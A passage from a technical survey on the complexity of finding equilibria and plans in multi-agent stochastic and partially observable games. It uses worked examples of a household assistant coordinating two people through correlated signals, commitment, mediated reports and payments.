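- In a perfect equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, whichever state the game starts from. Finding one is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, without further assumptions.
- In the weaker version, the condition holds only on average over the starting state. Without further assumptions, this is PPAD-hard for an error of c/S, where c is a constant and S is the number of states. For a constant error, the proof assumed PCP-for-PPAD.

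The average incentive to deviate can be small even when the incentive is large at a few states, and each of those states may correspond to a gate that fails. The proof therefore needs circuits that remain hard when a small share of the gates may fail, which the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture provides. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) proves this conjecture, so the weaker version is also PPAD-hard for some constant error, without that assumption.

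In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) reached a similar result at the same time. They proved that stationary Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in turn-based games with many players, even if each player controls only one state. They also showed that the problem is in PPAD when players act simultaneously. There is a polynomial-time algorithm if each player can earn rewards only at one state that they control and these rewards all have the same sign.

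*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) showed that, for two players who take turns, finding even an exact stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. It also gave a value for the unspecified constant in the hardness result, showing that with rewards between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard for any error below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006. This threshold is so small that the theorem doesn't rule out fast methods that are accurate enough for a household. With three players, some games have only one stationary equilibrium, and it involves irrational numbers.

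| What the policy may depend on | Nash equilibrium | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The state | PPAD-complete, even if two players take turns | PPAD-complete, even if two players take turns |
| The state and the time | PPAD-complete, but polynomial if players take turns | Polynomial |

(The entries are for approximate equilibria.)

The correlated version is hard even in games without the turn-taking that makes the signal useless. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows this for games in which both players affect the rewards at every state, but only one affects what state comes next. The signal can make a real difference in these games, yet finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players and two actions each. As before, the proof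 needs PCP-for-PPAD only for a constant error in the version that holds on average.

The same games become easy if a shared random draw at the start can pick a stationary policy for each player. Each player then follows a fixed rule, but Ana's action on Monday can reveal which rule Ben will follow on Tuesday. A signal that depends only on the current state can't link days in this way. The hardness therefore comes from requiring the joint recommendations to be memoryless.

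### Receiving the whole plan in advance

Backward planning also assumes that people hear each recommendation only when they need it. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study the case where each person gets their complete plan at the start, for example in a morning email from the assistant. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating even after reading their whole plan.

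In an example from the paper, Ana can stay at home, which is worth 1.25 to her, or go out to meet Ben. If both go to the concert, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to football, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they miss each other, both get 0. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to choose between the concert and football. Going out is worth 1.5 to Ana on average, so under backward planning she should go. But if she gets an email with "football" before she decides, she knows that going out is worth only 1 to her, so she stays at home.

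The remedy is to use only correlated equilibria in which every recommendation a person might receive is worth the same to that person. Always choosing the concert is one example. To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries a grid of possible values for each person and solves a linear program for each combination. With S states, H steps, n players and at most A actions each, it finds a normal-form correlated equilibrium with error ε in time S · (AH/ε)^O(n), times a polynomial in the number of digits in the input. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of players.

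Anagnostides and colleagues also show where this approach stops working. If the recommendations at different states must be independent, the problem is PPAD-complete in each of these cases:

- There are n + 1 players with two actions each at every state, the game has a compact description and only two steps, and the error is proportional to 1/n.
- There are three players and a constant number of states, and the error is exponentially small.

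A game with only one step can also be hard if each player has a huge range of choices. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that we can picture as two people who each set d dials between 0 and 1. Ana wants her settings x to match Ben's settings y. Ben wants his to match f(x), where f is a known function that takes one list of settings and returns another, possibly the same. Each player's loss is the squared distance from their target.

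If both follow definite plans, a Nash equilibrium requires x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, Ana's recommendation must be the average of the settings Ben might have received, and Ben's must be the average of the values of f at the settings Ana might have received. Every setting recommended to Ana is therefore an average of values of f at her possible settings. The paper calls a finite set of points with this property a fixed set.

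The theorem is that for every constant C ≥ 1 there is a constant c > 0 such that finding a correlated equilibrium with error d^(−c) is PPAD-hard if the equilibrium may use at most d^C pairs of settings. The limit on the number of pairs matters because applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point gives a list in which each point after the first is the value of f at the previous point. Such a list is a fixed set with an average error of roughly ε. The theorem avoids this shortcut by requiring a smaller error than a list of the permitted length can achieve.

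The paper proves a similar result for games with a constant number of players, where linear inequalities define each player's strategies and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. If N is the length of the game's description, the problem is PPAD-hard at an error exponentially small in N, and also at an error of N^(−c) assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Game trees written in sequence form have the same general structure, but the hard games in the proof aren't game trees.

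### Finding the best one

In a single-step game, a linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium. In a game with many steps, the best one may require players to remember what happened earlier. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) illustrates this with a game that continues only as long as both players cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben can each help with the washing-up or skip it. If either skips it, the arrangement ends for good.

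| | Ben helps | Ben skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana skips it** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each evening counts 2/3 as much as the one before, so helping forever is worth 6 to each of them. Skipping the washing-up earns 3 at once and nothing afterwards, so both are willing to help. But if they know which evening is the last, both will skip the washing-up that evening. Knowing this, they also skip it the evening before, and so on back to the first evening, when each gets 1. So the cut-off that made equilibria easy to find also removes the equilibrium in which both help, however late the last evening is.

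Gan and Majumdar avoid this by tracking the whole set of payoffs that equilibria might achieve from each state. Their algorithm starts with a set that is too large and repeatedly removes payoffs that can't be sustained. In the washing-up game, nobody can get more than 3 per evening, which is worth 9 if it continues forever. But if each of them is promised 9 from tomorrow on, helping today gives each only 2 + (2/3) · 9 = 8. Repeating the calculation with a promise of 8 gives 7.3, then 6.9, and the sequence approaches 6, the payoff they can sustain.

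In general, the algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium worth at most ε less than the best one, while allowing each person an incentive of up to δ to deviate. Recommendations come one step at a time and may depend on everything that has happened. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/(εδ(1 − γ))ⁿ⁺¹ for n agents. If no incentive to deviate is allowed, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a constant fraction of the best value. If the policy has to be stationary, finding a near-optimal one is intractable even when small incentives are allowed.

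### Adding private observations

So far, everyone has seen the state. When people also have private observations, the timing of recommendations affects how hard an equilibrium is to find. In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced extensive-form correlated equilibrium for games written as trees. Each person receives a recommendation only on reaching the decision it applies to. The coin toss between the concert and football works as an equilibrium with this timing, because Ana expects 1.5 when she hears "go out" and learns where to meet Ben only after she has left home.

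A polynomial-time algorithm can find an extensive-form correlated equilibrium of any game tree in which players remember their own observations and actions. Players receive advice one decision at a time, so there are only so many decisions at which someone might disobey and so many actions they might have been advised to take. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, players learn their whole plan in advance and can react to any part of it, including advice for situations that never arise, and the number of possible plans can be exponential in the size of the tree. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree, although polynomial-time methods exist for any fixed error.

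Cheval and colleagues compare finding any equilibrium with deciding whether one reaches a given total payoff. Their results cover games with chance events and any number of players:

| When recommendations arrive | Any equilibrium | One with a given total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| At each decision | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| All at the start, with the choice to follow them made beforehand | Polynomial | NP-complete |
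| All at the start, with the choice to follow them made afterwards | In PPAD for two players, in FIXP for more | PSPACE-hard |
| Never (Nash equilibrium) | FIXP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

(∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE.)

Private information alone can make the best equilibrium hard to find. If Ana and Ben share a payoff, the best correlated equilibrium is the best joint plan, because randomising doesn't help a team. Finding that plan is NP-hard on a game tree. But in two-player games without chance events, finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium takes only polynomial time.

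In a payoff table, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, but the last two rows show the opposite for game trees. A Nash equilibrium on a tree needs only one probability for each action at each decision. Cheval and colleagues construct games of polynomial size whose best normal-form correlated equilibrium has to mix exponentially many joint plans.

To apply these results to a finite-horizon POSG, we first have to unroll it into an exponentially larger tree. Finding some extensive-form correlated equilibrium then takes exponential time, whereas the known exact methods for Nash equilibria with general payoffs can take doubly exponential time. Finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium is NEXP-complete. The upper bound comes from unrolling the game and the lower bound from Dec-POMDPs, so even with a shared signal, this problem is no easier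 than planning for a team.

### Using a signal at home

An assistant could supply the random signal itself, but Ana and Ben would have to trust it to draw fairly and keep each person's advice private. In the game where each can insist or give way, the equilibrium with a total of 10.5 depends on this privacy. If Ana learned that Ben had also heard "give way", she would insist and get 7 rather than 6. With public signals, they could only take turns between Nash equilibria, whose totals are at most 9.33. (A mediator that also collects private reports faces the further problem of getting people to report honestly.)

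A coarse correlated equilibrium demands more of people, because they have to commit to following the advice before they hear it. The loser of the coin toss for the sofa would rather cancel the film, so the plan works only if nobody can back out. Even in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, Ana has a reason to follow her advice only if she expects Ben to follow his.

People can have good reason to follow the signal and still get a bad outcome, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The assistant could recommend dinner in the garden every night, for a payoff of 1, even though the kitchen would give everyone 10. Nobody could gain by disobeying alone. It could also always advise Ana to insist and Ben to give way, which leaves Ben with 2 every time. An algorithm that stops at the first correlated equilibrium it finds may return either of these. To get everyone out of the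 garden, the assistant has to search for a better equilibrium, which is the harder problem once people have private observations. Avoiding the outcome where Ben always gives way also requires someone to decide how much his payoff counts.

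## Restrictions on information and memory that make these games easier

Correlated signals make an equilibrium easier to find without changing the game, but we can also restrict the game itself. In the games used in the hardness proofs, unlike in most households, agents learn almost nothing about what matters from what they observe, and a good plan may depend on every detail of a long history.

### Observations that carry information

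In the hardness proof for POMDPs, the process picks a clause of a formula, and the agent's observations reveal nothing about which one. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) exclude such cases in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* with a condition called observability.

Let b and b′ be two beliefs, meaning probability distributions over the hidden state, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities they imply for the next sensor reading. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for every two beliefs,

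‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore predict noticeably different readings. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. If the only states are "Ana is awake" and "Ana is asleep", such a sensor is right 75% of the time.

The readings must distinguish any two beliefs, not just any two states. Suppose a sensor reports at random either whether Ana is at home or whether Ben is. Any two of the four possible states give the readings different probabilities. But if you believe that they are both in or both out, with equal probability, each of the four readings has probability 1/4. The same is true if you believe that exactly one of them is in, with equal probability for each, so γ is 0. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can still take exponential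 time if the condition holds only for pairs of states.

Under full observability, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose one assistant has followed Ana's sensor all day and estimates a 90% probability that she is asleep, while another has just been switched on and starts at 50%. Each "awake" reading divides the odds that she is asleep by 3. If her state doesn't change, five such readings lower the two estimates to 3.6% and 0.4%.

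If Ana may wake up or fall asleep in the meantime, that can't drive the two beliefs further apart, because both assistants apply the same probabilities to it. A misleading reading can, but on average readings bring beliefs together. If D measures how far apart two distributions are (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

expected D after the reading = D(b ‖ b′) − D(Ob ‖ Ob′).

Observability keeps the last term from being too small. This argument gives only slow convergence, so the planner might need to remember more steps than the whole problem has. Golowich and colleagues use a more careful argument to prove that the expected distance between the two beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · S, where S is the number of states.

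A planner can therefore work backwards using a table with one entry for each recent window of actions and readings. With A actions, O possible readings and H steps, it finds a plan within ε of the best in time

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. For a fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial, although the general problem is PSPACE-hard even to approximate. The condition puts no limits on how the state changes, and we can often improve γ by buying better sensors.

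The guarantee is still weak at household scale. With γ = 1/2 and 1,000 states, the bound on the distance falls below 0.01 only after 179 steps, more than an evening contains. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method exists if ETH holds, but ETH was refuted in October 2026, so their proof no longer rules one out.

### Sharing observations

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) extends this approach to several agents. It requires observability only for the agents' joint observations, so each agent's own view may be poor.

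Informative joint observations aren't enough by themselves. If Ana faces any hard POMDP and we add Ben, who sees the whole state but can't do anything, their joint observations are perfect, yet Ana's problem is as hard as before. Sharing information isn't enough either, because agents who share everything may still have useless sensors. Liu and Zhang prove that with only one of the two conditions, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, whether the agents' payoffs are shared or opposed.

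They study five patterns of sharing, which they take from the work of Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues:

| What the agents share | What stays private |
|---|---|
| Everything, at once | Nothing |
| Everything, one step late | Each agent's latest observation |
| Ana's observations at once, Ben's one step late, and all past actions | Ben's latest observation |
| Ana's observations and actions at once, Ben's observations d steps late, where only Ana affects the state | Ben's last d observations |
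| All observations, d steps late, where nobody affects the state | Each agent's last d observations |

In all five, beliefs are strategy-independent. This means that the probabilities of the state and of everyone's private information, given the common information, don't depend on the policies the agents have been using. For example, if Ana and Ben share everything one step late, each knows exactly what the other did up to the previous step and doesn't need to know the other's policy to work it out. With a delay of two steps, the property fails, because Ben doesn't yet know what Ana did a step ago and needs to know her policy to guess.

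Strategy independence removes the obstacle to backward planning that conflicting payoffs created. If Ana secretly changes her policy, the common belief stays correct. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at the last step. For each possible state of the common information, work out the probabilities of the hidden state and the private observations.
2. Set up a one-step game in which each agent chooses a prescription. The payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the recorded value of whatever common information comes next.
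3. Solve this game and record what each agent gets.
4. Go back one step and repeat.

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues developed this method for Nash equilibria, and call the equilibria it finds common information based Markov perfect equilibria. They solve one game for each common belief, which can save a lot of work. In their two-step example, 16 shared histories lead to only three beliefs. Liu and Zhang instead solve one game for each shared history, which lets them bound the running time and then shorten the histories.

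Without shortened histories, the method is slow. Its running time is proportional to the number of shared histories times a polynomial in the number of private histories and the other quantities. If agents forget nothing, the product of these two numbers of histories is at least (OA)^(h−1) at step h, where O and A are now the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. For two agents with two actions and two observations each, this bound is about 69 billion at step 10. Sharing more information raises the number of shared histories and lowers the number of private ones, but their product is still at least this large.

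Joint observability allows the planner to keep just a recent window of the common information. For all five patterns (with d fixed), this brings the running time down to quasipolynomial:

| Payoffs | What the method finds |
|---|---|
| Shared | An approximate Nash equilibrium, and with extra structure a near-optimal joint plan |
| Opposed | An approximate Nash equilibrium |
| General | An approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium |

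The results here don't cover Nash equilibria for general payoffs, because better information doesn't remove the difficulty that comes from conflicting payoffs. A payoff table is a POSG with a single state and no hidden information, so it satisfies every condition here, but finding a Nash equilibrium with a small error is still PPAD-hard.

Finding the best joint plan for a team is harder than finding an equilibrium because step 3 must then choose the best combination of prescriptions, which is NP-hard even for two agents. Liu and Zhang give three conditions that make this step easy: only one agent at a time affects the state, each agent knows everything the next one knows, or the problem splits into a separate part for each agent. Sharing one step late requires the third condition. The first two cover all the other patterns, though patterns with a delay of d steps also require the reward to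 split into one part per agent.

### When people hide what they want

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a fixed, private preference θ, while everyone sees the kitchen and what the others do. Ana always knows her own preference and Ben always knows his, so their observations together reveal the whole state, and joint observability holds.

However, the sharing patterns don't fit, because under any of them Ana's preference would become public at once or after a short delay. A team could agree to this, but in the model, sharing is automatic and truthful. If Ana can misreport, her report is an action, and the situation is the same as in the concert example.

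Strategy independence fails there too, because what the message "keen" reveals depends on whether Ana is honest. The belief would be strategy-independent if her keenness were drawn afresh every evening, because yesterday's message would then give no information about her keenness today. This assumption fits moods better than preferences, which usually last longer. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues describe a pattern of this kind, in which each agent has a private local state that doesn't depend on its previous one.

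They also mention a combined case, in which everybody sees all past actions and the agents have private information about a part of the state that nobody can affect. A fixed preference seems to be such a part, but the assumption can't hold in general for this case, because Ana's visible actions can reveal her preference and what they reveal depends on her policy. The assumption would hold if nobody could see her actions, but then the assistant couldn't learn from her either.

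Short windows are a problem even if we treat Ana's behaviour as fixed and plan only for the assistant. The assistant then learns about her preferences only from what she does, so observability would require almost every step to reveal something about them. If she mentions a nut allergy once in March, an assistant that keeps only recent observations will have forgotten it by April. The assistant should store what it learns about fixed preferences separately, as the coordinator does with its list of remaining types.

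### Limited memory

An agent with a stationary policy responds only to its latest observation. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that restricting teams to such policies makes the NEXP-complete planning problem NP-complete. A stationary policy has one entry per observation, so we can guess policies for all the agents and evaluate them in polynomial time. The same problem for one agent is also NP-complete, so spreading private information over several agents no longer raises the complexity class. Their theorem is about whether every agent can get a positive payoff, so it also covers agents with different payoffs.

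(Stationary policies made equilibria harder to find in the previous section. There we needed policies that were best responses to each other. Here we only need to check what a given set of policies is worth.)

However, the best stationary plan may be much worse than the best plan overall. In the tiling game, agents who react only to their latest observation can't tell most squares apart, so they fail unless the puzzle has a very simple solution.

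A little more memory can help a lot when payoffs conflict. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies games where everyone sees the state and each agent remembers the last K steps. Suppose Ana and Ben face the same choice about the washing-up every evening, and skipping it no longer ends the arrangement. Without memory, the only equilibrium is that both always skip it, which is worth 3 to each. If they remember one evening, each can start by helping and then copy what the other did last time. Both then help forever, and each gets 6. If one of them skipped it every evening while the other kept copying, the one skipping would earn only 5, and skipping every other evening would earn 5.4.

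Zhu and Lin prove that for every K, there is a Nash equilibrium in which all agents use K steps of memory. If the others remember K steps, an agent gains nothing by remembering more. Agents with a longer memory can also reach any equilibrium payoffs that agents with a shorter memory can reach.

These results show that equilibria exist, but not that we can find them quickly. Even with K = 0, where strategies are stationary, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Memory also makes the problem bigger. With 1,000 states and 25 joint actions, remembering one step gives 25 million combinations to plan for.

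Uncertainty about the other person brings back the need for a long memory. Suppose Ben follows one of several simple rules, chosen before the game starts. Ana knows how likely each rule is but not which one he follows, so his rule plays the same role as a hidden type. Zhu and Lin show that Ana's best response may need unlimited memory, even though each rule needs only K steps of memory and the state is still fully visible. Finding that response amounts to solving an infinite-horizon POMDP.

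### Conflicts with a common measure

Some conflicts are mild enough for Nash equilibria to be easy to find. Suppose Ana and Ben each shower at 7 or at 8. Both prefer 7, but if they choose the same time, the water runs cold.

| | Ben: 7 | Ben: 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: 7** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Ana: 8** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

We can give the four outcomes the numbers 4 (both at 7), 5 (Ana at 7, Ben at 8), 5 (the reverse) and 2 (both at 8). Whenever one person changes their time, this number changes by exactly as much as their own payoff. A function with this property is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. If Ana and Ben take turns to improve their own payoffs, the potential rises each time, so they can't return to an earlier outcome, unlike the pair who chased each other between the kitchen and the garden.

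Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, use this idea for POSGs with independent transitions and observations, where only the rewards connect the agents. At each step there has to be a function φ such that

rᵢ(s′, a′) − rᵢ(s, a) = φ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a)

whenever only agent i's own part of the state and its own action change. Shared payoffs are a special case.

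They also assume filter stability, which means that the distance between any two beliefs shrinks to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value at every step. The effect is like that of observability, but for almost the opposite reason. Usually, the state changes so randomly and the readings are so noisy that nobody could learn anything lasting from them. Using only the last m steps then changes a policy's value by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1). For H = 50 steps and ρ = 1/2, a window of 18 steps keeps this change below 0.1.

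The agents learn without sending messages or seeing each other's actions. In each round they play many episodes with fixed policies, estimate which action works best after each window of recent history, and shift their policies only part of the way towards it so that they don't overreact to each other. With high probability, at least one round's policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The bound on the running time is quasipolynomial and, unlike the bound for Liu and Zhang's general method, doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents.

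The constants are again enormous. With a window of 18 steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and every reading at least 10% likely in every state, the theorem requires more than 10⁸⁵ episodes per round. It also assumes that the policies the agents try along the way visit the important situations often enough, an assumption Jordan and Kamgarpour list as a limitation.

A household assistant would violate most of these conditions. Its purpose is to change Ana's situation, so transitions aren't independent. A fixed preference never changes at random, so filter stability fails too. The agents may also reach a poor equilibrium, such as dinner in the garden.

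### What solvers can do

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) presents a solver that gives each agent a fixed number of memory states. An agent's action and next memory state depend on its latest observation and current memory state. The solver improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, which is fast but can get stuck at a suboptimal joint policy.

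Suppose Ana and the assistant get 2 if both choose the garden, 6 if both choose the kitchen and −10 if they choose differently. At first, each picks the garden with probability 0.9. Ana's average payoff is then 0.8 for the garden and −8.4 for the kitchen, so she settles on the garden, and the assistant follows.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this by making the solver optimistic at first. It maximises the average of e^(λr), where r is the reward, instead of the average of r, which gives high rewards much more weight. With λ = 1, the garden scores 6.7 and the kitchen 40.3, so Ana switches to the kitchen and the assistant joins her. The solver gradually lowers λ until it maximises the ordinary average. It also changes policies only part of the way at each update, because if an agent never tries something, the others can't adapt to it.

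On several standard Dec-POMDP benchmarks, the solver matches the best existing methods and comes close to the optimum, and it does better with more memory states. It runs in polynomial time, which doesn't contradict the NEXP bound because fixing the memory puts the problem in NP, by the same guess-and-check argument as for stationary policies. The solver also only finds a plan that no single agent can improve alone, which may be far from the best plan.

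Other solvers use special structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents one for large problems in which actions and observations are predictable and only the starting state is uncertain, as in many robotics tasks. This restriction also lowers the worst-case complexity. Under a fixed joint plan, each starting state leads to exactly one course of events, so the plan needs entries only for the histories that can occur. Each agent has at most as many of these as there are states times steps, which again puts the problem in NP. An assistant that shares Ana's goal in a completely predictable flat is an example, because only her type is hidden from it.

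Escudie and colleagues found a way to plan backwards in games between two opponents without assuming that either player knows the other's policy. Some earlier methods treated both policies as if they were announced, so they could produce strategies that a real opponent could exploit. In the new method, each player tracks their own policy so far and every situation it could have led to, whatever the opponent did. The player can always update this record because it doesn't depend on the opponent's actual choices.

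The solver computes values for a sample of situations and extends them to similar ones, which works because a small change in the situation changes the value only a little. It finds ε-optimal strategies on a range of benchmarks and matches or beats earlier methods. But a policy still needs an entry for every private history, so the method doesn't improve on the exponential worst case.

Benchmark results like these show that many games are much easier than the worst case, but they don't guarantee that a new game will be. They are also subject to a selection effect, because researchers can usually confirm that a plan is close to optimal only when another method can already solve the problem.

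## What this means for an assistant that serves several people

Most of the restrictions that make these games easier don't fit Ana and Ben's household. But a designer can also change the game by choosing the assistant's role. The assistant can act as one more player, announce its policy before anyone else acts, collect private reports and give private advice, or arrange payments.

### One more player

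Suppose the assistant does whatever seems best at each moment, given what it believes. To predict the outcome, its designer has to find an equilibrium between Ana, Ben and the assistant, which is PPAD-hard even if everyone sees everything. There may also be several equilibria, and the designer has to know which one Ana and Ben expect. Looking for the best one doesn't help much, because it is hard even for games written as payoff tables. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably get close to the highest total payoff in any Nash equilibrium of such a game.

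In the concert example, where Ana is keen with probability 1/2, the assistant in this role always books the concert. The total is 2.5, but it could be 3 if Ana were honest.

### Announcing a policy first

An assistant can also commit to a policy that everyone knows in advance. Games in which one player commits first and the others respond are called Stackelberg games.

Suppose Ana can cook for just herself or for herself and Ben, while the assistant can either do Ben's paperwork or help in the kitchen. Ben makes no decisions. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell, and the assistant tries to maximize the total.

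| | Ana cooks for herself | Ana cooks for both |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant does the paperwork** | 1, 3 | 0, 7 |
| **Assistant helps in the kitchen** | 1, 0 | 2, 4 |

Without commitment, the assistant does the paperwork, because this gives a higher total whatever Ana does. Ana expects this and cooks for herself, for a total of 4. If the assistant commits to helping in the kitchen, she cooks for both and the total is 6. It does better still by committing to a coin toss. Cooking for both then earns Ana 1 on average, the same as cooking for herself. If she breaks the tie in Ben's favour, the total is 6.5. (Helping slightly more than half the time would give her a definite reason to.)

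For a table with two players, we can find the best commitment in polynomial time by solving one linear program for each action Ana might take. Each program finds the best mixture for the assistant among those that make that action her best response. The designer then picks the best of these mixtures.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard if there are three players, or if the second player has a private type. Both conditions apply to an assistant for Ana and Ben. If Ana has ten types and five actions, there are almost ten million ways to assign an action to each type, and the method above would need a linear program for each way. Having several steps is a further obstacle, because finding the best commitment on game trees is NP-hard even with two players, as *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) points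 out.

Commitment can also make people's messages more informative. In the heating example, Ana knew the best compromise but wanted a setting half a point lower, and only three vague messages were possible. If the assistant instead promises to use whatever number she names, she names her favourite, and the total discomfort averages about 1, compared with 3.7 for the three messages. Without the promise, the assistant would correct for the half point, and precise numbers would become meaningless again.

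In the concert example, commitment doesn't help. Whatever rule the assistant announces, both types of Ana send the message that makes the concert most likely, so the best total remains 2.5.

### Private reports and private advice

When the assistant acts as a mediator, Ana privately tells it what she knows before each decision. It replies with a recommendation, which she is free to ignore. The recommendation follows a rule fixed in advance, which can use everything that anyone has reported so far. If nobody can gain by lying or disobeying while the others are honest and obedient, the result is a communication equilibrium, which Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson introduced in 1986.

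People could use more complicated codes, but the revelation principle lets a designer ignore them. Suppose that under some rule, Ana does best by exaggerating. We can build a new rule that takes her honest report, exaggerates it exactly as she would have, and passes it to the old rule. If she lied to the new rule, the old rule would just receive a different message, which she could have sent before and which would have served her no better. So she has no reason to lie.

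For the concert, the designer has to choose two numbers, the probability q of booking the concert if Ana reports that she is keen and the probability r if she reports that she is lukewarm. The expected total is

2 + q − r/2.

A keen Ana is honest if 4q ≥ 4r, and a lukewarm Ana is honest if r ≥ q. Both conditions hold only if q = r, so the best choice is q = r = 1, which gives a total of 2.5. Solving a small linear program finds this choice.

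Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to do the same for any game tree in which players remember their own observations and actions. They add the mediator to the game as a player. If z runs over the possible endings of this larger game, the program is

maximise Σ p(z) · x(z) · u(z), where everyone is honest and obedient,

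subject to, for every person i and every strategy y,

Σ p(z) · x(z) · uᵢ(z) · [ y(z) − y\*(z) ] ≤ 0, where everyone else is honest and obedient.

Here p(z) is the probability of the chance events that lead to z, x(z) is the probability that the mediator gives the replies that lead to z, and u(z) is what the designer wants to maximise, such as total payoff. The number y(z) is the probability that person i says and does what leads to z, and y\*(z) is the same probability if person i is honest and obedient.

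The condition covers a huge number of strategies y, but we can express it with linear constraints instead of listing them all. We add one variable for each situation Ana might face, including those after an earlier lie, and require it to be at least as large as the value of each thing she could say or do there. Working backwards through these situations gives the value of her best deviation, which must not exceed the value of honesty.

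The program also stays fairly small because it only has to consider one liar at a time, tracking what has really happened and what that person has claimed. Its size is therefore at most proportional to the number of people times the number of tree nodes times the number of players' sequences of observations and actions.

The best Nash equilibrium is harder to find than the best rule for a mediator because the problem involves multiplying Ana's unknown strategy by Ben's. With a mediator, the revelation principle lets us assume that Ana and Ben are honest and obey, so only the mediator's rule is unknown.

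Finding the best correlated equilibrium on game trees is also NP-hard, even though it too involves a mediator. Zhang and Sandholm attribute this to the mediator's memory. A mediator that only gives advice can't use what Ana told it when it advises Ben, so it plans like a forgetful player or a team whose members can't talk. A mediator that collects reports and remembers them has all the group's information. The reports therefore remove the difficulty of having information spread over several people, while the honesty conditions deal with the conflict between those people.

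The tree for a POSG still grows exponentially with the horizon, which puts the problem in EXP, whereas finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium is NEXP-complete. The problem remains PSPACE-hard, because a POMDP is the special case with one person and a mediator who knows nothing useful. With two people, two actions and two observations each, and ten steps, the program could have around 10¹⁸ nodes.

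In Zhang and Sandholm's tests, even a small bargaining game, with 5,632 possible endings, took 17 minutes to solve. When players couldn't lie but could stay silent, it took less than two seconds, because the mediator had far fewer false claims to consider. The best total payoff also rose from 0.82 to 15. An assistant that can check what people tell it, for example against a calendar, may therefore achieve much more than one that has to rely on their word.

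### Rules without chance

People may dislike an assistant that makes decisions at random, but forbidding this can lead to a worse outcome and make the best rule harder to compute. Suppose Ana and Ben could also watch a film, which is worth 0.8 to Ana whatever her type and 1.8 to Ben. If the assistant can't randomize, the best rule is always to choose the film, for a total of 2.6. But the assistant could offer Ana a choice between the film and a lottery that gives an 80% chance of the concert and a 20% chance of football. If she is keen, she takes the lottery. If she is lukewarm, both are worth 0.8 to her, so she is willing to take the film. This raises the expected total to 3.1.

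Conitzer and Sandholm (2014) proved in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that, for one-step problems without payments, finding the best rule is NP-complete if the rule can't use chance and tractable if it can. Chance makes the problem easier because a linear program can then choose any probability between 0 and 1, instead of having to make each one exactly 0 or 1. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Open problem* that finding the best rule without chance is NP-hard even if only one person has anything to report.

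The linear program for rules with chance is polynomial only when the number of people is fixed, because the rule needs an entry for every combination of their types. If each person has ten possible types, the rule needs 1,000 entries for three people and ten billion for ten people.

### Payments and promises

Payments can solve the concert problem. Suppose Ana has to pay Ben 2 whenever the assistant books the concert. If she is keen, the concert is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to her, so she asks for it. If she is lukewarm, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so she admits that she is lukewarm and gets 0. The assistant books the best option every time, and the total is 3 again.

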